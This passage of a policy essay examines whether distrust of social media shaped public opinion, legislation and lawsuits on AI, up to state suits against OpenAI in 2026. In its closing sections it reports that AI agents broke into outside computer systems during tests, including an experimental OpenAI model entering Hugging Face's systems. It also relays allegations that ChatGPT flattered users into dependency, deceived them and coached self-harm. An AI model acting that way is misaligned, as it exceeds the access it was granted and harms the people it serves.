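Neither set of experiments tested whether a social media scandal lowers trust in AI, but the results suggest that the answer depends on whether people group social media and AI together. People might hold the failings of Facebook's news feed against ChatGPT if they think of both as "algorithms", but they have less reason to do so if they think of them as products of different companies.

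Longoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 299 people in which an algorithm, a person or a brand miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Most people assumed humans were responsible for the brand's mistake, which may explain why they did not hold it against other brands as much.

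If the same is true outside the laboratory, different complaints about social media should affect trust in AI differently. The Cambridge Analytica scandal was largely about human decisions over who could obtain users' data, so people may have blamed Facebook's managers without blaming other companies. Complaints that automated feeds keep teenagers scrolling are more directly about an algorithm and might spread to AI more easily. These experiments don't test this prediction, and the mistakes in them all involved the same kind of work, whereas choosing posts for a feed is quite unlike answering questions.

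Inherited distrust might also make people react more strongly when AI fails. In another of the experiments, Longoni and colleagues first asked 400 people how uncomfortable they were with new technology. The questions included whether they agreed that technology makes it too easy for governments and companies to spy on people. The more uncomfortable people were, the larger the gap between their judgements of a second algorithm and a second person. There was no reliable gap among the most comfortable people. If social media made some people uneasy about technology, those people may now draw wider conclusions from every AI failure. It would then make little sense to divide their distrust into an inherited share and a share AI had earned, because each would add to the effect of the other. But the researchers did not ask where the discomfort came from.

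A more direct test would describe the same chatbot to everyone but randomly name its maker as Meta, OpenAI or an invented start-up. Half of the participants would first read a reminder of the harms of social media. If the reminder lowered trust only in Meta's chatbot, the distrust would be specific to the firm. If it lowered trust in all three, people would be extending their distrust of social media to the whole industry, or to algorithms in general. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a related design with 4,200 people, but varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI was using AI. The same method would work for varying who makes it. The 2026 verdicts in lawsuits over social media could also serve as reminders, if a survey had asked the same people about AI before and after.

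### Inherited or earned?

People's stated worries about AI are mostly about things that social media did not do. In ACSI's survey, 43% named less contact between people as their top worry, 37% named job losses for future generations and 31% named the risk to their own job. Only the first resembles an old complaint about social media. Axios (2026) attributes Americans' apprehension to AI executives' predictions of job losses, along with data centres, higher energy costs, misuse of AI and overreach by the federal government.

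Some of this is fear about the future rather than distrust that AI has earned through failures. Many of the job losses are still forecasts, and a person can fear them without distrusting AI companies. People who take the executives' predictions seriously are trusting them on that point. Still, the fear comes from what AI companies say and do, and it would probably exist even if Facebook had never existed.

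Few people seem to think of social media when they think of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%. Only 2% mentioned social media. This is a weak test of whether people connect the two, because the question asked for a type of AI, and people may not realise that AI chooses the posts in their feeds. They may also carry suspicion from social media over to AI without remembering where they got it. But the Pew figures give little sign of the perceived connection that trust transfer theory depends on.

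Early disappointment with Facebook and Google may have made young people more suspicious of AI. In the Brookings surveys, the youngest fifth lost confidence in technology companies faster than any other age group. In 2026, 42% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, told Harris that AI would harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 33% to 39% of older generations. But members of Generation Z are also looking for the entry-level jobs that AI seems most likely to replace, which would worry them whatever they thought of social media.

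Party differences are harder to explain as distrust carried over from earlier technology. Between 2018 and 2021, Republicans' confidence in Facebook, Amazon and Google fell over 50% more than Democrats' did, yet Axios reports that Republicans are significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. If their distrust had carried over to AI, they should now be the more suspicious party. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans were also more likely to say their opinion of AI had improved over the past year (44%, compared with 35% of Democrats).

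The Harris Poll links Democrats' growing scepticism to job losses, AI's effect on the environment and the concentration of wealth and power in a few companies. It attributes Republicans' trust partly to the Trump administration's support for AI. Both explanations concern AI and the politics around it, although people had already complained about a few powerful companies in social media.

Meta, X and TikTok have also become relatively more popular with Republicans, so opinions of social media companies and AI companies are moving in the same direction within each party. Spillover could explain this, but so could a common cause, just as easily, because party leaders talk about both kinds of company and several companies now belong to both industries. Either way, the distrust that Republicans felt in 2021 did not stop them from warming to AI companies within five years.

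## How lawmakers applied the experience of social media to AI

Members of Congress were comparing AI to social media within six months of ChatGPT's release, though few Americans think of social media when they think of AI. These lawmakers argue that Congress acted too late on social media and must not make the same mistake with AI. This argument has influenced laws about chatbots and children, and proposals about who can sue AI companies. Rules for the most powerful AI models borrow mostly from other fields, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine.

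### The hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened a hearing on AI with a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two other witnesses that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

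Other senators agreed. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, recalled that the government had chosen to get out of the way of online platforms, and listed child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales among the results. Chris Coons said Congress must not act as late on AI as it had on social media. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified, said delay matters because with social media "many unfortunate decisions got locked in". At a later hearing, Richard Blumenthal said the mistake had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

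The senators mostly expressed regret at their own slowness, not distrust of AI companies. Blumenthal praised Altman as constructive, and Durbin called it historic that large companies were pleading with Congress to regulate them. The senators did distrust voluntary restraint, which Blumenthal said many social media platforms had lacked. Marcus went further, saying the big technology companies' plan boiled down to "trust us" and asking why anyone should. But his evidence was that OpenAI had drifted from its original mission and become beholden to Microsoft, so his distrust was based on an AI company's own conduct.

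### Section 230 and the first bill

Much of the hearing concerned Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If someone posts a damaging lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but usually not the website. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the website to a company that rents out a billboard. The law also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

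Senator Lindsey Graham thought social media companies' legal protection from lawsuits had gone too far. He described a mother who complains three times that an app's users are bullying her child, gets no reply, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. He asked the witnesses to agree that this must not happen again.

Section 230 does not protect a company that creates the harmful content itself. A social network passes on what other people have written, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers, although it does so at a user's request and after training on other people's writing. Axios' *First look* (2023) reported that legal experts and lawmakers doubted whether the law covered these answers. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection and that AI needed a new approach to liability.

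A month after the hearing, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) in the US Senate. The bill would have removed Section 230 immunity for any claim in which the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence", but kept the protection for removing material. It would not have created a new offence, so a victim would still have had to show that the company had broken some other law, for instance by being negligent.

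Hawley's AI bill is the most direct attempt to write the lesson of social media into AI law. "We can't make the same mistakes with generative AI", Hawley said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. He and Graham agreed that social media had gone wrong and that companies should face lawsuits, but they had different mistakes in mind. Graham's example was a company that failed to act against abusive users. According to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), Hawley told the Senate that companies had used their shield from lawsuits, which he called a subsidy, to censor people they disliked.

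NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objected that the bill would endanger autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines. The wording was so broad that a social network that used AI to translate a user's post might have lost its protection for that post, even if the user had written everything harmful in it. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and it did not pass.

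### The vote on state AI laws

In 2025 Cruz and other Republicans tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The plan began as a ten-year ban in President Trump's tax and spending bill (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A later version would have denied certain federal subsidies to states that kept their AI rules. Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies in competition with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from the bill.

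Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposed moratorium on state AI laws "Section 230 on steroids". The comparison is loose, because Section 230 blocks certain lawsuits against social media companies and other online platforms, whereas the moratorium would have stopped states from making or enforcing many kinds of rule. But Section 230 relieved a young industry of legal pressure before anyone knew what harm it might do, and the moratorium would have done the same for AI.

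Blumenthal had cited Congress's failure to legislate as a reason for it to act sooner on AI, but Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that because of this failure Congress should not stop the states from acting. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", she told the Senate. In a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill that she and Blumenthal had been promoting for years.

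These arguments persuaded fewer senators than the margin suggests. Shortly before the vote, Blackburn herself had agreed to a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and performers. Cruz thought the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had not backed out. After she did, even he voted to remove the moratorium.

Opponents of the moratorium also had reasons unrelated to social media. Most Republican governors wanted to defend their states' powers, and Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep a state law against AI copies of singers' voices. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who was suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products with impunity.

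### What California's chatbot law took from social media

The vote left states free to write their own rules. On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. These are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) announced the law together with one requiring warning labels on social media and another on age checks by app stores and operating systems. Newsom spoke of chatbots and social media as a single danger to children.

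A bill's provisions are a better test of influence than speeches, because politicians can easily mention two technologies in one speech. The table compares SB 243 with the US Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), the leading federal bill on social media and children. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) contains the final text of SB 243, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyses the spring 2025 draft.

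| Provision | Kids Online Safety Act, as introduced in 2025 | SB 243, spring 2025 draft | SB 243, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Only a study of age verification | None | None, but some duties apply to users the operator knows are minors |
| Design duties | A duty of care to prevent harms such as compulsive use | No unpredictable rewards and no encouragement to use the chatbot more | For known minors, a break reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content |
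| Disclosure | Notices to users and public reports | Regular reminders to all users that the chatbot is not human, and outside audits | A notice if a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a person, and yearly reports on crisis referrals |
| Private right to sue | None; public authorities enforce it | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation | Yes, for at least $1,000 per violation |

The draft's ban on unpredictable rewards draws most clearly on the experience of social media. An app that sometimes offers something exciting and sometimes nothing gives people a reason to keep checking it. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the ban because other digital services had long used such rewards to hold users' attention. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) noted that the average user of Character.AI,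 a popular companion service, spent around two hours a day on it, about as long as people spend on platforms like TikTok.

This ban on rewards was still in the bill in July, but the legislature dropped it, along with the audits, before Newsom signed the law. Industry groups had opposed the bill, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that the ban would violate the constitutional right to free speech. By then, courts had suspended two California laws on the design of online services for children, including one on addictive feeds. If legislators dropped the ban because they had learned from regulating social media that such rules were hard to defend in court, that experience made the chatbot law weaker.

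The break reminder that survived may not reach many people, because the first one appears after three hours. Even someone who spent the average two hours on Character.AI in a single sitting would not see it. Some teenagers presumably stay on much longer, and they may be the ones who most need it.

California went further than the federal bill on lawsuits by letting anyone injured by a violation sue the operator, much as Graham had wanted for victims of social media. TechNet, a trade group, wanted only the state's attorney general to enforce the law. It complained that a company might be sued because a glitch had delayed a reminder.

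SB 243's central safety duty is based on experience with chatbots themselves. An operator must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from producing material about suicide or self-harm, and must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. To justify the bill, its author, state senator Steve Padilla, cited the death of a Florida teenager who had become attached to a chatbot. His statement did not mention social media. The notice that a chatbot is not human has a precedent in a 2018 California law against using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way. That law covered social networks, among other websites.

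SB 243 does not tell operators how to find out who is a minor. A separate law partly fills this gap. It requires developers to request a signal about a user's age, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a follow-up bill. This rule covers many kinds of apps, so the state did not have to decide whether chatbots resemble social media.

Other states have copied more from social media policy. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and complained that many of them transplant "ineffective social media approaches" such as age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose was writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation.

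### Rules with no social media ancestor

A second California law of 2025, SB 53, requires companies that develop the most powerful AI models to publish a frontier safety framework. This is a plan for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and for deciding what to do if it could. The Kids Online Safety Act has no similar requirement. Social media bills mainly protect a service's users, whereas these frameworks are also meant to protect people who have never used AI, for example from a weapon that a model helped someone build.

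The federal proposals of autumn 2026 were mostly of this second kind. In September several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products might threaten human existence, and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They cited the break-ins and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The same two senators had justified their 2023 bill largely by what social media companies had done, but by 2026 they could point to AI's own record.

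Members of both parties proposed a "kill switch" that would let a person shut an AI system down, and Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

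Two proposals look more like social media bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is also the core of the Kids Online Safety Act. But courts have applied such duties to makers of ordinary products for generations, so the negotiators may not have taken the idea from social media. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers.

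Congress has not acted noticeably faster on AI after its experience with social media. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. At the end of the month, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, although Blumenthal had named the lack of voluntary action as one of the failings of social media companies. Congress has not finished legislating on social media either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the House passed a children's online safety bill without a duty of care, while a Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which includes one, on 5 August 2026.

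### The case against the comparison

Altman objected to the comparison with social media in 2023. "This is not social media", he told the senators, and it needed a different response. A person using ChatGPT works alone and can check or change the text before anyone else sees it. Fake news written with a chatbot still has to spread through social media or some other channel. He also said that OpenAI's business model was not based on advertising and that the company would love people to use ChatGPT less, because it was short of computer chips.

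His description fits someone drafting a letter better than a teenager confiding in a companion chatbot every evening. It also described only one company's business at the time, and companies can change how they make money. Still, the two technologies differ in the harm they might do. Blumenthal called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare about AI, and social media has no close equivalent.

Early rules may also fit the technology poorly. California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether the product can "sustain a relationship", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may not know which general-purpose products this covers. At the 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might rush to regulate it anyway.

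The history of Section 230 supports this caution more than the senators acknowledged. Congress passed the law in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, and has left it largely intact. The senators' main example of a mistake was therefore a law passed early that, in their view, later suited the industry badly. Durbin described it as relief for "a period of time", but it has no expiry date. Legislators who worry about both acting late and acting badly could write laws that expire unless Congress renews them, as the override of state laws in the Trahan–Obernolte draft would.

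Some people deny that Section 230 was a mistake. *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, credits the law with one of history's greatest outpourings of speech and commerce. It argues that Congress should give AI the same protection it gave the early internet, and warns that refusing could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts".

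Those who oppose restraint mainly cite competition with China. In September 2026 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to. "But we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", he said, because the United States would lose its edge to China, with serious consequences for national security. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) contrasts Johnson with Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, who called on Congress to act immediately.

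Johnson's argument is strongest against a ban like the one Sanders proposed, because the United States could fall behind if American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not. The argument has little force against SB 243, since a chatbot that refers a suicidal teenager to a helpline gives China no advantage. Its force against rules on testing powerful models is somewhere in between, depending on how long the rules delay a release.

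### Why the choice of precedent matters

People who compare AI with an earlier technology often propose a remedy borrowed from it. At the 2023 hearing, Graham used social media to argue for a right to sue. He then pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence and asked whether AI companies should need one too. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one medicines undergo before sale. Altman rejected the comparison with social media but accepted the idea of a licence. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for global rules. A licence would restrain OpenAI, but a large company might also obtain one more easily than a new competitor could.

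*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. Others would require developers to show that certain risks are below a fixed limit before they proceed. Several use international inspection as a model. One examines nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits how much the operator must pay and requires the operator to carry insurance. Section 230 also limits an industry's liability, but it usually leaves the victim with no claim against the company.

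The nuclear precedent has obvious weaknesses. Software is easy to copy and hide, unlike uranium, which inspectors can find and measure. Private companies also lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Hatz nevertheless thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it can show which policies will not work for AI and partly because it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The comparison with social media can be defended in the same way, because legislators can learn from it that an industry becomes harder to regulate as it grows, even if chatbots don't resemble news feeds.

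In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) warn of an "analogy trap", in which officials fit AI into a familiar category and overlook whatever that category leaves out. Officials who treat AI as a platform tend to give individuals rights to information and redress, but these do little about AI's effects on public debate as a whole. Treating AI as a product leads to checks before sale, which may come too late to influence the design of the underlying model. A legislature that thinks only of social media may similarly write careful rules on children's screen time and none on AI agents that break into computers.

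The European Union drew on more than one precedent. It regulates online platforms under the Digital Services Act of 2022, and Blumenthal acknowledged at the hearing that Europe was ahead of the United States on social media. Its AI Act of 2024 borrows heavily from product safety law, sorting AI systems by the risk of their intended use and requiring checks on high-risk systems before sale. Europe had already regulated social media when it passed this broad AI law, which suggests that legislators can act on AI without first regretting a failure to regulate social media. But critics cited by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think the product model suits general-purpose AI poorly, because it focuses on a system's entry to the market and too little on what happens afterwards.

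## Lawsuits against social media companies and then against AI companies

Lawyers have borrowed from the fight over social media more directly than lawmakers have. In 2026 two juries found against Meta over harm to young people, and the company agreed to pay the states more than $12 billion. By mid-October nine states were suing OpenAI, partly with the same arguments. They also accuse OpenAI of things that were not in the cases against Meta, such as giving dangerous medical advice and losing control of AI agents.

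### The tobacco suits of the 1990s

Lawyers suing social media companies often cite the tobacco litigation as their model. For about 40 years, cigarette companies defeated nearly every smoker who sued them, mostly by persuading juries that smokers had chosen to take the risk. In 1994 Mississippi got round that defence by suing for the cost of treating sick smokers who relied on public health care, since the state had not chosen to smoke. Almost every other state sued too, as Stan (2026) recounts in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The lawyers obtained internal documents in which companies acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, which they had denied in public. In 1998, after four states had settled separately, the largest companies agreed to pay the other 46 about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop aiming advertisements at young people.

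Some of the lawyers who had sued tobacco companies later sued social media companies. Motley Rice was New Mexico's outside counsel against Meta, according to the judgment of the state's First Judicial District Court (2026). The firm grew out of one that had led many of the states' tobacco suits.

Comparing social media to tobacco makes the case against social media companies look stronger than it is in one respect. By the 1990s, nobody could seriously dispute that smoking caused lung cancer, but researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health. It is therefore harder for a plaintiff to prove that an app, rather than something else in her life, made her ill.

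### The results against Meta and YouTube

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian identified in court papers as K.G.M., brought the first such case to reach a jury. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and later developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers showed the jury a Meta document in which the company wrote that to "win big with teens" it had to "bring them in as tweens". Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never listed social media as a cause.

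The jurors had to find only that the platforms had been a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the companies had caused all of them. On 25 March 2026 they found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta owes 70%, or $4.2 million. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, as Huamani (2026) reports in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*.

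Kaley's trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to show both sides how juries respond to such claims before about 2,000 similar suits go ahead. Her case may have been unusually strong, since the plaintiffs' lawyers put it forward first, and an analyst quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) doubted that it was typical. The Daily Journal reported that the second plaintiff settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection, without any payment from Meta. Jury selection for another trial, of Meta and Snap, began in late October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

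In New Mexico's case, a jury decided on 24 March that Meta had misled the public about how safe children were from sexual predators on its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law at $5,000 each, a total of $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled without a jury that the platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms the health or safety of a whole community. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the damage, Tech Policy Press reported. Meta said it would appeal, and the state's attorney general expects that to take "months, if not years", according to News From The States.

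The largest sum came from a settlement that Meta reached with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if rival platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Teenagers will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and blocked from both between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the deal the same day, though the Daily Journal reported that she questioned whether Meta would ever owe the extra payments.

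Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement did not establish that the states' accusations were true. It also lets individuals and school districts continue their own suits (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

### Suing over the design and the promises

To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs sued over things the companies had done themselves rather than over what users had posted.

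In the Los Angeles case, Kaley's lawyers argued that the apps' design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, had kept her on the apps and harmed her, regardless of what other people had posted there. The New Mexico case focused mainly on Meta's promises. A company that tells parents its app is safe when it knows otherwise is making a false statement of its own.

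The second approach also helps states because most consumer protection laws require an attorney general to prove that a statement was misleading, but not that it made any particular child ill. The New Mexico jury could therefore count violations without deciding what had caused anyone's depression.

Meta says that the design argument is an improper way around Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. The objection has some force, because an endless feed of dull posts would hook nobody, which makes it hard to separate harm caused by the feed's design from harm caused by its content. Kuhl rejected Meta's argument several times, and the New Mexico court rejected the company's Section 230 defence, but the appeals in both cases are still to come. If Meta wins on this point, the ruling will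 weaken claims about design more than claims about false promises.

### The first ruling on a chatbot

Lawyers were using the design argument against AI companies before any jury had accepted it. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who later lobbied against the moratorium on state AI laws, sued Character Technologies and Google, which had ties to the company. Her son Sewell had killed himself after months of conversations on Character Technologies' service, Character.AI. Her lawyers included the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that represented Kaley.

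The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the right to free speech protects a chatbot's words as it protects films and video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product, so Garcia could sue over design defects, such as poor age checks, but not over the ideas the app expressed.

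Strictly speaking, Judge Conway left the free speech argument open, although Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, writes that the judge "swatted" it down. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the law would then allow a claim. Character.AI later settled with Garcia, so no jury weighed the evidence and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Courts elsewhere can follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to.

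Her distinction between design and ideas is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to a news feed. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts are about, but a complaint that a chatbot encouraged a boy to die is largely about its words. Plaintiffs reply that the words result from the company's decision to design a system that imitates affection and agrees with its users. If courts accept this, almost any harmful answer could count as a design defect. If they don't, the argument that succeeded against Instagram may fail against chatbots in the most serious cases, even though chatbot companies have a weaker claim to protection under Section 230.

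### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint also names Sam Altman and makes ten claims, including negligence, fraud, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At that rate, OpenAI would owe $750 million for as many violations as the New Mexico jury counted.

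The only decision in the Florida case so far is about which court should hear it. A federal judge sent it back to the state courts in September (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan (2026), *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not seem to have ruled on that request yet.

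On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. All eight had joined the settlement with Meta seven weeks earlier. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states shared lawyers and that long passages of their complaints were identical (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The table compares the main claims against OpenAI with those against Meta. Everything in the last column is an allegation that no court has yet tested at trial.

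| Claim | Against Meta | Against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| False assurances of safety | Meta misled families about the risks to children. The New Mexico jury agreed. | OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe and reliable when it was not. |
| Engagement and dependency | Features such as infinite scroll encouraged compulsive use. The Los Angeles jury agreed in Kaley's case. | Flattery and imitated emotion keep people talking and make them dependent on the chatbot. |
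| Children's data | Meta collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The states settled this claim. | OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. |
| Harmful answers | No equivalent | ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, feeds delusions and helps people plan suicide or violence. |
| Rogue agents | No equivalent | OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers and deceived their users. |

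The lawsuits are most alike in their claims about safety assurances. The states say several things made OpenAI look safer than it was, including its origins as a non-profit, an allegedly broken promise of computing power for safety research, and age ratings of 12 and 13 for its app. They cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers.

The engagement claims against social media and AI companies have the same structure but describe different behaviour. Instagram gave Kaley other people's approval, and she told the jury that she used to run to the school bathroom to check her "likes". ChatGPT generates the approval itself and, according to Arizona's complaint, encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. Social media companies profit from long sessions because users see more advertisements. The states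 will need evidence that OpenAI also gained from long conversations, since Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he would rather people used ChatGPT less.

The claims over children's data depend on what each company knew. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, but it applies only to services aimed at children or to companies that know a user is a child. In June, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Meta had not met the law's consent requirements, if the law applied. She left the question of what Meta knew for the trial, which the settlement cut short. The states suing OpenAI therefore have no final ruling on this point to cite. Some rely on state law instead, as Montana does with its privacy statute.

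### The claims that are new

The states say that ChatGPT itself coached people to harm themselves or others. This claim has no real counterpart in the cases against Meta, whose users wrote the posts on its platforms and where the predators on Instagram were other people. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed one family's suit the same day, over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had talked with the chatbot about philosophy for three months. The two groups say it convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

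The claims about rogue agents are newer still. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman that the model had gained access to several networks "without reasonable controls or oversight". Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed that letter. Iowa's complaint includes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho's refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Consumer protection law may be a poor fit for these claims, because the companies whose systems the agents entered had not bought a product from OpenAI or relied on its promises.

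### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI responds that it has strong protections for young people, including parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. It says nearly nine in ten teenage users use the chatbot for learning, information or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). On the agents, the company says it is reviewing its "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July break-in.

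The average of about 14 minutes a day is fair evidence against the suggestion that ChatGPT hooks teenagers in general, especially compared with the two hours a day that Meta's settlement still permits. It is weaker evidence about the users who came to harm. If 95% of teenagers spent seven minutes a day with ChatGPT and the other 5% spent two and a half hours, the average would still be about 14 minutes.

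The teenage version of ChatGPT may help OpenAI more. CP24's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate it. Better protection now could weaken the case for a court order restricting the product, though it would not excuse any earlier deception. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

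OpenAI has made broader legal arguments in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A court that agreed ChatGPT is not a product would reject Conway's approach and much of what private plaintiffs have borrowed from the Los Angeles case. The states' deception claims would be less affected, because OpenAI's promises to the public are its own statements whether or not ChatGPT is a product.

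### What carried over from social media

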